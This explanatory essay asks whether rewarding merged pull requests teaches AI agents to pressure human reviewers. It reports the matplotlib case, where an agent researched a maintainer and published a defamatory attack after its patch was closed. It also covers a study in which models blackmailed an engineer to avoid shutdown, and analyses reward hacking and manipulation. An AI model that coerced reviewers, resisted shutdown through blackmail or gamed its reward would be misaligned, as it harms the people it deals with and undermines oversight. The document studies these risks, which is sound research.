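# Do Objectives Such as Merged Pull Requests Reward AI Agents for Pressuring Human Reviewers?

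## A rejected pull request, an attack on the reviewer, and the basic terms

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as editing code, posting comments or sending messages. Much of the work people give agents ends with someone else's decision. A software project accepts or rejects a proposed change, a customer confirms that a support request is solved or complains, and a manager approves or questions a payment. Here, "reviewer" means anyone whose approval the agent needs. An agent can improve its chances of approval by doing better work, but also by pressuring the reviewer through repeated requests, guilt or threats of embarrassment.

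People who build and study AI agents disagree about whether objectives such as merged pull requests lead agents to pressure human reviewers. Some think that rewarding approval rewards anything that wins it, including badgering. Others blame the instructions people write for agents and the human quarrels that language models imitate. Still others think acceptance by real people is a sound measure of good work. In a much-discussed example of such pressure from February 2026, an agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code.

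### The matplotlib incident

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Volunteers look after it, and users download it about 130 million times a month. Its code is on GitHub, a website where software projects store their code and discuss changes to it. Outsiders propose a change by opening a pull request. A maintainer, who looks after the project and decides what enters it, then merges or closes the request.

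In February 2026 the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, operated by an AI agent with the persona "MJ Rathbun", opened pull request 31132 at matplotlib. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it working on their own computers. The copy of the pull request in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* is dated 10 February, but *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) gives the opening date as 9 February.

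The change was small. Someone had already pointed out in a GitHub issue, a public note on the project, that matplotlib could join arrays of numbers faster by swapping one function for another. The agent made the swap in three files where it judged this safe. It cited benchmarks from the issue, which showed that the swap reduced running time by 36% in one case and 24% in another.

The issue carried the label "Good first issue", as Willison (2026) noted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Matplotlib's maintainers reserve that label for easy tasks that bring newcomers into the project, and the project's *Contributing guide*, as worded in June 2026, warns that they will close AI-generated pull requests for these issues. On 11 February Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the agent's pull request, explaining that the issue was for human contributors. His own account, The Shamblog's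 *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes the closure as routine. The project required a human in the loop for any new code who could show that they understood the change.

The agent logged what it did next in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, under the comment "Research the target", and found at least seven merged patches of his that also improved speed. It compared a 25% gain from one of his patches with its own 36%, left out the 24% case, and called the difference in treatment hypocrisy. Then, under the heading "Counterattack", it recorded writing a "scathing" blog post, publishing it and linking to it from the closed pull request. The post accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened by the agent's patch, was guarding a "little fiefdom", and had acted out of insecurity. According to The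 Shamblog, the agent had also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as fact.

Shambaugh replied in the thread that the project aimed for speed but also wanted to save reviewers' time and bring in new programmers, and that a contributor who disagreed with a decision should first ask for an explanation. A day after the attack, the agent published a second post, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". Mossdorf reported in *WTF*, a news item for the German outlet heise, that the agent admitted to crossing a line, apologised and promised to read project guidelines more carefully. The agent kept submitting code to other projects.

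Observers dispute what caused the attack. The third part of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and that the hostile post came 8 hours into that 59-hour stretch. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously, though he allowed that its operator might have started the session with instructions to retaliate against anyone who got in the way. The activity record is stronger evidence of autonomy over the full 59 hours than during the attack, because a person would not steer a program for that long without sleep but could do so for the hour or two the attack took. In an interview with Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh accepted that a person could have been steering for part of the time.

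Willison thought an unsupervised OpenClaw agent could plausibly behave this way, and that an owner could also easily prompt it to. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* called the agent "likely prompted by its operator". The operator later came forward anonymously and denied prompting it, which Shambaugh thinks is more likely than not to be true. The denial and the agent's configuration file are mainly relevant to the view that instructions and imitation are to blame.

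### How a reviewer decides, and who pays for the decision

A contributor who wants to change a project copies its code, edits the copy and opens a pull request, which shows every changed line with an explanation. In its pull request form, Matplotlib asks contributors why the change is necessary, what problem it solves, whether they tested it and whether AI helped write it. Maintainers read the change and may ask for revisions, and the contributor replies or edits the code. Eventually, someone with permission to change the project merges the change into it or closes the request.

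*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) distinguishes five roles of a pull request: it groups changes for testing and merging, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, records the reasons for them, records who proposed and who approved them, and lets strangers take part. When deciding whether to merge one, maintainers consider whether the change fits the project's design and conventions as well as whether the code runs. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that acceptance also depends on the contributor's reputation, past dealings with the project and responsiveness during review. A contributor's standing mattered long before agents arrived, often for good reason, since a maintainer who merges a stranger's code may have to repair it later.

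A pull request's outcome is a crude signal of its quality. "Closed" can mean that the code was bad, that it clashed with other work, or that its author gave up. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) used merge decisions from mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, as labels of quality. It had to discard 504 of the 985 rejections it examined because they had closed without any maintainer engaging with the code. Even when maintainers do object to a contribution, they may not say why. Raskin and colleagues found that maintainers gave no reason for most of the pull requests they flagged or closed as "AI slop", meaning low-value generated contributions.

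A support ticket follows a simpler process. A customer reports a problem, the help desk opens a ticket, and a worker or an AI agent proposes a fix. The ticket closes when the customer confirms that the fix worked. Many help desks also close a ticket if they have marked it as solved and the customer doesn't object within a set number of days. Their statistics then don't distinguish customers who gave up from those whose problems went away.

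In both settings, the reviewer bears the burden of the review. The customer has to try the remedy, and the maintainer, who is usually unpaid, has to understand code that somebody else wrote. Manita and Amari see one pattern behind the recent troubles of open-source projects: AI has reduced the effort needed to produce contributions but not the effort needed for trustworthy human review. Pressure adds to the reviewer's work. Closing pull request 31132 was routine, but after the post that followed, Shambaugh spent hours of the same day writing a public reply before the accusations could spread.

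Agents created 17 million pull requests in March 2026, according to *AI & I*, a podcast that interviewed GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle. Treude and Baltes give a figure of more than 17 million a month for June 2026, but they cite a news article from that month and may be repeating the March count. Six months before March, the number was about 4 million, according to Longport's *AI Agents Arrive, GitHub Is "Swamped"*, an investor site's summary of reporting by The Information. At a later point in 2026, people and agents together were merging 220 million pull requests a month, according to a chart that Willison described. Counts of agents' pull requests probably leave out a good deal of agent-written code that people submit under their own names.

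The effect on reviewers is harder to measure. Faros AI, a company that sells analytics on developers' work, compared periods of low and high AI use among 22,000 developers. Treude and Baltes report that in the periods of high use, the median time in review was 441.5% longer and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review. A vendor's before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI alone caused the change. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop by the end of July 2026, nearly all of them from the preceding year. These came from only 76 projects, and two of those accounted for 42% of them, so the burden evidently falls very unevenly. The true number must be higher, because the search found only pull requests where a maintainer had put a word such as "slop" in the title or a label. Some projects have responded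 by limiting who may contribute.

### How an objective reaches an agent

An outcome objective is a goal defined only by an end result, such as "merged" or "closed". It can be a training reward, a goal given in a prompt, or a selection metric. People who argue about whether objectives cause agents to pressure reviewers often have different forms in mind.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program or a person gives each attempt a numerical score, called the training reward. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely and the behavior in low-scoring attempts less likely. An outcome reward depends only on the end result.

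Suppose a model makes eight attempts to get a patch accepted, and the three that end in a merge receive a reward of 1 while the other five receive 0. Training then makes everything the model did in the three successful attempts somewhat more likely, including the careful benchmark, the clear description and, if one of them contained it, a reproachful comment to the reviewer. Over many thousands of attempts, coincidences tend to cancel out, and training favours the actions that raise the merge rate. Whether reproachful comments raise it depends on how reviewers react.

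Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The standard example in programming is a model that has to make a failing test pass and edits the test instead of fixing the code. An agent that gets a merge by wearing down a maintainer is reward hacking if the people who set the reward wanted good code. If they only wanted merges, perhaps to build up an account's reputation, the agent did what they wanted and the fault lies in the objective.

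A prompted goal, by contrast, is an instruction to a finished model, and it changes what the model does without changing its weights. MJ Rathbun's goal came from its operator, who told it to find bugs in scientific software projects, fix them and open pull requests, according to the copy of the operator's statement in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. That instruction did not include getting the pull requests merged. If the agent was trying to get its pull request merged when it attacked Shambaugh, it had either extended the instruction or got that aim from somewhere else.

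The third route is through selection metrics, the figures developers or buyers use to choose between models or products. Logicstar publishes one, a running table of merge rates by coding agent. In one snapshot, the rate was 93.38% for OpenAI's Codex, 83.74% for Cursor's agent, 77.44% for GitHub's Copilot and 80.34% for human contributors. The rate is the share of closed pull requests that were merged, so it leaves out those still open. Only 55% of all the pull requests Cursor's agent had opened had been merged. The rate also combines decisions by strangers with those by users who merge changes they requested themselves. A company that keeps whichever version of its agent scores higher on such a table is selecting for everything that raises the score, even if it never trains on merges.

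The remedies therefore differ. An operator can quickly rewrite a prompt, but a habit learned in training stays in the model's weights and reaches operators who never asked for it. A bad metric can cause harm when buyers choose agents by score without knowing how the scores were earned. The matplotlib incident is direct evidence only about the prompted goal. The operator had switched between models from several companies, and the record contains no evidence that any of them had rewarded a model for winning over maintainers.

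### Persuasion, deception and pressure

Reviewers expect contributors to argue for their work, so an agent does nothing wrong just by trying to change a maintainer's mind. Whether the attempt is wrong depends on how the agent makes it, as three invented messages about the matplotlib patch illustrate.

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind with true, relevant reasons that they can check. An example is "In the simpler case the new call takes 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63. The script is attached if you want to run it yourself." A maintainer who reads this learns more about the patch and can still reject it without penalty.

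Deception gets approval by making the maintainer believe something false. For example, an agent that ran no tests might write, "I ran the full test suite on every supported system and everything passed." The message may be courteous, and it gives the maintainer what looks like a good reason to merge. The maintainer may discover that the claim was false only after merging, if at all.

Social pressure influences a decision by making refusal harmful or unpleasant for the person deciding, through repetition, guilt, shame, urgency or threats. For example, a maintainer might receive this message: "This is my fourth message. Thousands of users are paying for your delay, and I am writing a post about who is responsible." The maintainer learns nothing new about the code from this, only what he will face if he keeps refusing.

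Real messages usually mix pressure with legitimate content. Repeated messages aren't necessarily pressure, since matplotlib tells contributors in its own guide to follow up if they have waited more than a few days. Urgency can be honest, as when a patch closes a security hole. True statements can also serve as pressure. Shambaugh's record of contributions was public, and the agent noted in its log that "Research is weaponizable". In its post, the agent also made a real argument that a project should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it, and Shambaugh responded to the substance of that argument. The agent's guesses about his insecurity, and its decision to publish them with his name attached, had no bearing on the merits of the patch. Anyone who wants to score agents for pressure will have to separate it from legitimate content within a single message.

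Sycophancy, a much better-known fault of language models than badgering, means telling people what they want to hear to win their approval. A sycophantic message about the same patch might praise Shambaugh's performance work as the finest in the library and say what an honour his review would be. Flattery and badgering are opposite in tone, but both target the reviewer without changing the patch, and either can serve the aim of getting it merged. A developer who tests an agent only for flattery could therefore miss bullying. MJ Rathbun went from accusation to apology in about a day while its assignment stayed the same, and it is unclear from the public record whether the apology corrected the earlier conduct or was another way of getting maintainers to accept its code.

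## The view that rewarding approval rewards pressure

Suppose a company trains a coding agent with a reward of 1 for a merged pull request and 0 for a closed one. The company wants good patches, and maintainers merge those more often. But the reward depends only on the maintainer's decision, so it reinforces anything that makes a merge more likely, whether a cleaner patch or a threat to name the maintainer in public. The hours Shambaugh spent answering MJ Rathbun's accusations would not have lowered this reward, and neither would any distress the post caused him.

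In this account, an agent can learn to pressure reviewers without anyone intending it. The company may dislike pressure, and the model may have no ill will or any other feeling towards maintainers. If pressure raises the merge rate and the reward doesn't count the harm to the reviewer, training will reinforce pressure for the same reason that it reinforces tidy code.

### Two routes from the agent to the merge

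An agent can get a patch merged by improving the code until the maintainer reviews it and decides it is worth having. It can also send messages that make the maintainer tired, guilty or afraid of exposure, until refusing seems worse than giving in and he merges code he would otherwise have rejected. The agent receives a reward of 1 in either case.

Honest argument also changes maintainers' minds, so it needs to be distinguished from pressure. One useful test is whether a message would help a bad patch as much as a good one. A script that measures running time helps only if the new code is faster, but a reproach puts the same pressure on a tired volunteer whether the code is good or bad.

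Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed a way to draw such routes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) represents an agent's decisions, relevant facts about its surroundings and its objective as points joined by arrows, and shows how to read from the diagram what the agent could have an incentive to control. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-part test. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. A maintainer's exhaustion passes the test if the agent can write to him without limit and exhausted maintainers merge more. The incentive disappears if the agent cannot contact him or if his tiredness does not affect his decisions.

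These diagrams can only rule incentives out. Everitt and colleagues point out that a missing path proves the agent has no such goal, but an existing path proves only that one thing can depend on another. A diagram of the merge decision can therefore show where pressure might increase the agent's reward, but whether it does depends on how reviewers respond.

The same paper distinguishes reward tampering, in which an agent improperly influences the process that produces its reward, from merely exploiting a badly written reward. When the reward is a merge, the human reviewer is a large part of that process. An agent that edits a failing test interferes with a file, which a developer can restore.

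### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A maintainer has rejected an agent's patch once, and the agent can respond in four ways. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a merge and 0 otherwise, so its average reward equals the chance of a merge.

| Response to the first rejection | Chance of a merge | Advantage over the mean of 0.23 |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the patch | 0.30 | +0.07 |
| Press the maintainer, with the patch unchanged | 0.20 | −0.03 |
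| Revise and press | 0.42 | +0.19 |
| Accept the refusal | 0 | −0.23 |

The last column matters because many current training methods score each attempt at a task relative to other attempts at the same task. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes one such method, GRPO, step by step. The model attempts a task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. The table leaves out the division, which would scale all four figures by the same factor.

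Pressing adds 0.12 to the chance of a merge for an agent that is already revising. Pressing without revising scores slightly below the mean, so training discourages it, while pressure combined with real improvement becomes more common. A developer who checked only the quality of the merged code would see progress. Accepting the refusal scores lowest, although a maintainer would often call it the right thing to do.

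This could quickly change an agent's behavior. For example, an agent might start by choosing each response a quarter of the time. Its probability of choosing a response is proportional to *e* raised to that response's score, and every update adds the response's advantage to its score. After one update, the share of attempts that contain pressure rises from 50% to 53.9%. After twenty, the agent revises and presses 91% of the time, revises quietly 8% of the time and almost never accepts a refusal.

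If pressure annoys the maintainer, revising and pressing might succeed only 25% of the time, less often than revising alone. With the other numbers unchanged, the share of attempts with pressure still rises at first, to about 53% after four updates, because pressing succeeds more often than giving up and the agent gives up often. The share then falls to 33% by the twentieth update, as revising without pressure becomes more common. So a company that stopped training early could release an agent that presses more often than it did before training, even though pressure makes good work less likely to succeed.

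Some refusals cannot be overcome by revising the code. Shambaugh, for example, closed pull request 31132 because matplotlib had reserved the issue for human newcomers. If revising has no chance of success in such a case and pressing has a chance of 0.04, the mean of the four responses is 0.02, which puts the two with pressure above the mean and the two without below it. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives rare successes a larger advantage. A single merge in a group of eight attempts has an advantage of about 2.6, whereas each merge in a group where half succeed has an advantage of 1. A reward for merges therefore favours pressure most clearly where a project has firmly refused for reasons of policy.

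### How the argument developed

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) applied the worry about tampering to systems that act only by writing text. Safety researchers had studied these systems comparatively little, perhaps because they assumed text alone could do little harm. The paper lists ways an agent might get a person to do what it wants, and several would be familiar to a maintainer: guilt-tripping him, suggesting that his friends would disapprove, or threatening to withdraw.

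Its definition of manipulation has two parts. The person must respond in a way that benefits the agent, and must do so because the agent has bypassed rational deliberation, induced a faulty mental state, or put the person "under pressure, facing a cost". Benefit here means a better score on the agent's objective. The definition doesn't require intent, so it can be applied without settling what a language model intends. Under this definition, a maintainer who merges a patch to stop a campaign against him has been manipulated.

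Kenton and colleagues singled out two dangers. The first is feedback tampering, in which a badly designed training process gives an agent an incentive to manipulate a person into rating it more highly. The second is that an agent persuades a human gatekeeper to give it more freedom, such as access to the internet. A maintainer can be both rater and gatekeeper, since a merge may be the agent's reward and also lets its code into software that other people run. A manager who approves an agent's actions is even closer to the gatekeeper the paper describes. But the paper was a warning and included no experiment, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet studied how to measure manipulation by language agents.

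*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists when the agent's actions can affect its reward by changing the person's behaviour or state of mind. Intent, in the paper's limited sense, means that the system behaves as though it were planning to have that effect, which distinguishes a consistent pattern from an accident. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of the influence. Harm is hard to define because people disagree about which influences leave someone worse off, and hard to measure because that requires guessing how the person would have fared otherwise.

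Covertness does not describe the matplotlib incident well. MJ Rathbun published its accusations and linked to them from the pull request, so Shambaugh knew what the agent was doing. Carroll and colleagues would call influence that a person notices and does not accept coercion, whereas Kenton's definition counts it as manipulation. But Carroll and colleagues elsewhere reserve "coercion" for cases that leave the victim only one acceptable choice, and a maintainer can nearly always refuse. Public shaming therefore falls between the categories. A developer who tests an agent only for hidden influence could miss it, which is a reason to score social pressure separately.

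Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that models also learn manipulation from their training text, but they expected training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice. They also suggested that a company's cycle of retraining and adjusting a recommendation system could favour manipulative strategies even when the training reward did not. The same could happen to coding agents that a company compares by merge rate. With the invented numbers above, a version that revises and presses would have a merge rate 12 percentage points higher than a version that only revises.

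Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) later found, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that models trained on simulated users' feedback learned to manipulate those users, even when only 2% of them were susceptible. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found more fabrication and coercive language in models whose reward came almost entirely from shifting a listener's belief. In both studies, language models played the people. This limits how far the results apply to maintainers because simulated humans have quirks that real ones lack, as Kenton and colleagues had warned.

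Wei and colleagues also found that some honest strategies, such as logical appeals, were associated with large shifts in belief. They argued that because the reward did not distinguish these from dishonest strategies, training could favour whichever were easiest to discover. This strengthens the argument that rewarding merges rewards pressure. An agent may lack the skill to write a better patch but can write a reproach in one sentence, so it could learn to pressure reviewers early in training even if good work would eventually bring more reward.

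*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that training strengthens whichever internal patterns lead to behaviour that gets those patterns reinforced. Wanting reward is one such pattern, but a set of narrow habits can score just as well if it covers the situations that occur in training. An agent could therefore acquire a rule like "when a maintainer objects, mention the users who are waiting" without representing merges as a goal.

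So disputes about whether models come to care about reward don't settle this one. The evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning shifts models towards pleasing whatever grades them. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this finding on the open model Olmo 3, but the effect did not appear. Even if it never appeared in any model, training could still strengthen a habit of pressing maintainers by rewarding the merges that pressure produces.

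### What has to be true of reviewers, training and the reward

The argument depends on three conditions, and a developer could in principle check each of them.

An objective rewards pressure only if pressure sometimes works. Carroll and colleagues observed that a system with little power over people will probably have no incentive to change them, and if a maintainer closes rude threads unread, an agent learns only that rudeness fails. Whether real reviewers give in is an empirical question, but pressure need not work on most of them. If a few volunteers give in and the rest resist, an agent that can use past comments to identify those few gains by pressuring only them. The average effect of pressure across all reviewers would then understate the incentive.

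For training to reward pressure, some of the model's attempts must also contain it. An agent that can only submit code will never try reproaching a maintainer. One that can also post comments, look up his history and publish web pages has many more ways to pressure him. Carroll and colleagues noted that a system optimising over a longer period has more opportunities to manipulate. An agent that can return to a pull request every day for a month can wear someone down with repeated replies.

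Finally, the reward must leave out the bad effects of pressure. A longer period partly helps the reviewer here. If the reward covers only one pull request, it doesn't change when the maintainer later blocks the agent's account. Over a year of dealings with the same project, the block reduces the number of merges, and that loss may outweigh the early gain. But the reward still omits the maintainer's lost evening unless somebody records it and subtracts it. In the worked example, a penalty of more than 0.12 for pressing would make quiet revision the better choice.

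These conditions fit training rewards. With some adjustment, they also fit selection metrics, where different versions of an agent replace repeated attempts. They fit a prompted goal less well, because an agent told to get a patch merged would have to work out for itself that pressure might help, or already have a habit of pressuring reviewers.

### Whether an incentive becomes a behaviour

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and reply that many incentives have no effect on behaviour. Carroll and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it has had too little data or training, lacks the ability, or has settled on a decent strategy that no small change would improve.

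Reinforcement learning does supply a link between the two, and Soubki and colleagues give it an exact form. Choose any trait that a judge can score from the text alone, such as whether a comment presses the reviewer. Call an output's score *s* and the model's average score *T*. Let *ω* be the probability of an output after a training update divided by its probability before. Then the change in the average is

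ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The trait becomes more common by an amount equal to the covariance between having the trait and gaining probability. This is part of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average from one generation to the next. In the worked example, an attempt scores 1 if it includes pressure and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance at the first update is 0.039, so the share of attempts with pressure rises from 0.50 to 0.539. If an incentive affects which attempts training reinforces, it is, to that extent, already changing behaviour. The equation accounts for changes between one version of a model and the next, but Soubki and colleagues state that it can't forecast a whole training run.

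They also showed that a trait can spread even when it isn't rewarded directly. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the researchers varied how often the suggestion was right. When it was right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three training runs at each level produced models that followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. At 50%, one of the three runs did. At 10% and 25%, the suggestions had almost no influence on the trained models. Agreement with the suggestion spread when it coincided with correct answers often enough.

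Pressure could spread in the same way. If persistent agents both test their patches more thoroughly and send more reminders, rewarding their merges would reinforce the reminders even if no maintainer ever gave in to one. But rewarding agents for passing automated tests could have the same side effect, so pressure that spread this way would not be evidence against merges in particular. To blame the merge objective, a researcher would have to show that pressure itself raised the merge rate. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a related way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, partly because such disputes have so far relied mostly on verbal arguments.

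The sceptic's best argument is that a model may rarely or never try pressuring reviewers during training. If no attempt contains the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait cannot grow, however much reward it would have earned. The arithmetic experiment drew 12,800 answers in each run, so a habit that appeared once in 10,000 attempts would have turned up about once, too seldom to have much effect. Companies train models to be polite, and a polite model may hardly ever threaten anyone. Williams and colleagues similarly noted that manipulation was not guaranteed to emerge in their own study, because they started from a safety-trained model and relied on random sampling to find anything better. The model still learned to manipulate within a few rounds. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models placed in four games with deliberate loopholes often learned to exploit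 them without being told to.

A likely reason is that training can produce the extreme behaviour gradually, through small variations on what the model already does. An agent that follows up politely after three days, as matplotlib invites contributors to do, may sometimes follow up after one day. If that gets more pull requests merged, daily reminders become common, and some of them will mention how many users are waiting.

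A capable model may also reason about its own habits and reject some of them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the Alignment Forum essay, concedes that the essay left out reflection and deliberation and that these might be the main influence on what AI systems want. Reflection could lead an agent to recognise bullying and hold back, or to justify it, as MJ Rathbun did when it described its attack as a stand against prejudice.

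The selection argument also doesn't explain why a model would reproach a reviewer in the first place. Reinforcement makes an existing behaviour more common, so the behaviour must have come from somewhere else. The model may have learned it from the many human quarrels in its training text, before anyone rewarded it for a merge.

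## The view that instructions and imitation cause the pressure

Language models learn to write by predicting text written by people, and much of that text is quarrelsome. Programmers complain about rejected patches, customers threaten bad reviews, and bloggers expose each other's hypocrisy. According to the rival explanation, giving a model trained on this text a character to play is enough to cause the pressure. An operator gives it a stubborn character and a task, a person with authority rejects its work, and the model does what such a character would do in the text it learned from. One commenter on The Shamblog thought the agent had no feelings to hurt and was just responding "the way it sees other responses on the internet".

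This account explains how MJ Rathbun could respond to a rejected patch with a public accusation without having learned the tactic through thousands of rewarded attempts. If it is correct, changing an agent's instructions, or the stories it learned from, should change how much it pressures people even if its rewards stay the same. Models that were never trained on merges should also pressure reviewers.

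### What the operator told the agent

In an anonymous statement in mid-February 2026, which The Shamblog reprinted, MJ Rathbun's operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator recalled telling the agent to set timed reminders for almost everything, including checking its GitHub mentions, finding projects, opening pull requests and answering comments. The agent also had to blog about its work, so that the operator could read the posts instead of receiving messages. When it attacked Shambaugh, it did so on a blog where it already posted routinely.

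The operator supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words, such as a question about what code it had fixed. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it stands between two denials and is almost certainly missing a "not". After the agent passed on the negative reactions to its post, the operator says they only told it to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology to Shambaugh and notes that nobody knows why the operator left the agent running for six more days.

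OpenClaw agents take their personality from a plain-text file called SOUL.md, which they read at the start of each session because they otherwise remember nothing from the previous one. MJ Rathbun's copy described the agent as important and as "a scientific programming God". It also included instructions to hold strong opinions, stop hedging, call things out and champion free speech. The passage that best fits the incident begins "Don't stand down" and tells the agent not to let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate it. An agent with that instruction could easily mistake a maintainer's refusal for bullying.

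Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", the file also had rules against being an asshole and against leaking private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game". The attack on Shambaugh broke the first rule, so the agent followed some of its instructions at the expense of another.

Shambaugh was struck most by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes a jailbreak, an elaborate prompt designed to get around its safety training, and he found no sign of one. Supporters of the instructions view think this shows how little encouragement a model needs. It can also count against their view, because the milder the instructions were, the more of the hostility must have come from the model.

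The origin of the instructions is also uncertain. The file ended by allowing the agent to update it as the agent learned who it was, provided it told the user. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added. If the agent added them, a model wrote them, and they may reflect what the agent had been reading rather than what the operator wanted. Early on, the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But the free-speech line misspells "amendment", which people do far more often than language models, so a person probably wrote at least that line.

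The operator switched models to keep any one company from seeing everything the agent was doing. If the file's main lines stayed the same while the models changed, the file is the obvious common factor in the agent's conduct. But the public record doesn't show which model wrote the post, and the agent attacked only one maintainer, so another company's model might have moved on to the next bug after reading the same file instead of writing the post.

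### Shambaugh's odds

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent.

He bases his case for autonomy on many small observations. The blog and the GitHub tools were in place before the dispute. The agent researched him widely and wrote two posts of about 1,000 words back to back, with obvious factual errors, faster than a person could have done by hand. Its prose had the usual marks of generated text, whereas the operator's statement had spelling mistakes, a wandering style and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which a troll would be unlikely to arrange, and the hostile post stayed up after the apology, which suggests that nobody was monitoring the site. The personality file in the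 operator's statement also matched one the agent had published, apart from some missing lines at the end.

Much of this evidence indicates that no human wrote the attack, but a human could still have ordered it. The operator could have done so in one short message and left the research and writing to the agent, with the same speed and style. The evidence against that possibility is weaker. It consists mainly of the operator's denial, comments in which the agent said its operator corrected it after the incident, and the absence of further attacks. The agent's comments are weak evidence, and Shambaugh called one of them confused in The Shamblog's earlier post on the forensics. In that comment, the agent wrote that its operator had told it not to waste tokens on arguments with maintainers, but it also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself.

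In support of the 20%, Shambaugh pointed out that the operator was anonymous, apologised half-heartedly and could have invented the whole account, including the file. The only public logs are of the agent's actions on GitHub. The operator could have sent it messages throughout the 59 hours of activity and might have wanted attention or amusement. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News. This would have given an operator a motive, though Shambaugh suspects the creators were opportunists unconnected to the agent.

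He left a 5% chance that a human was posing as the agent, because no agent was known to have carried out such an attack before and because an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

Within the 75%, Shambaugh distinguishes between an operator writing a combative file and an agent gradually making its own file combative, and he thinks the truth lies somewhere in between. Either would fit the view that instructions and imitation were to blame. But his odds are about how far a person intervened on the day. The 75% therefore also covers a model that had learned to pressure reviewers during training, since it too would have acted without direction.

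### Blackmail and the stories models have read

Researchers cannot tell from a single incident whether the behavior came from the character or from the model that played it, so they have built situations in which they control both the goal and the obstacle. The best-known example is a 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Models from across the industry acted as agents in fictional dilemmas, and some chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reprints a model's reasoning from one version. The model's goal was to serve American interests, and its job was to answer email. It read emails showing that a man named Kyle was about to decommission it and was having an affair. It wrote that using the affair could count as blackmail, but went ahead because being decommissioned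 would stop it from serving its goal.

A threat to expose an affair is plainly social pressure, and nothing in the test rewarded the model for obtaining Kyle's agreement. For some models, having a goal and a person in the way was sometimes enough to prompt the threat. However, the model faced being switched off, which is a much more serious obstacle than a closed pull request.

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation for the blackmail is the best evidence for imitation. They considered whether Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, whether it might be a side effect of other training, or whether it came from the initial training on human text and safety training had failed to replace it. They now think the last is largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. When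 the model was given an agent's role, it seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself.

Two of their experiments support this. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to sabotage cancer research, and it misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think a different name detaches the model from the character that safety training gave it. Naming an agent MJ Rathbun and calling it a programming god may have a similar effect, though it is unknown whether a Claude model wrote the attack.

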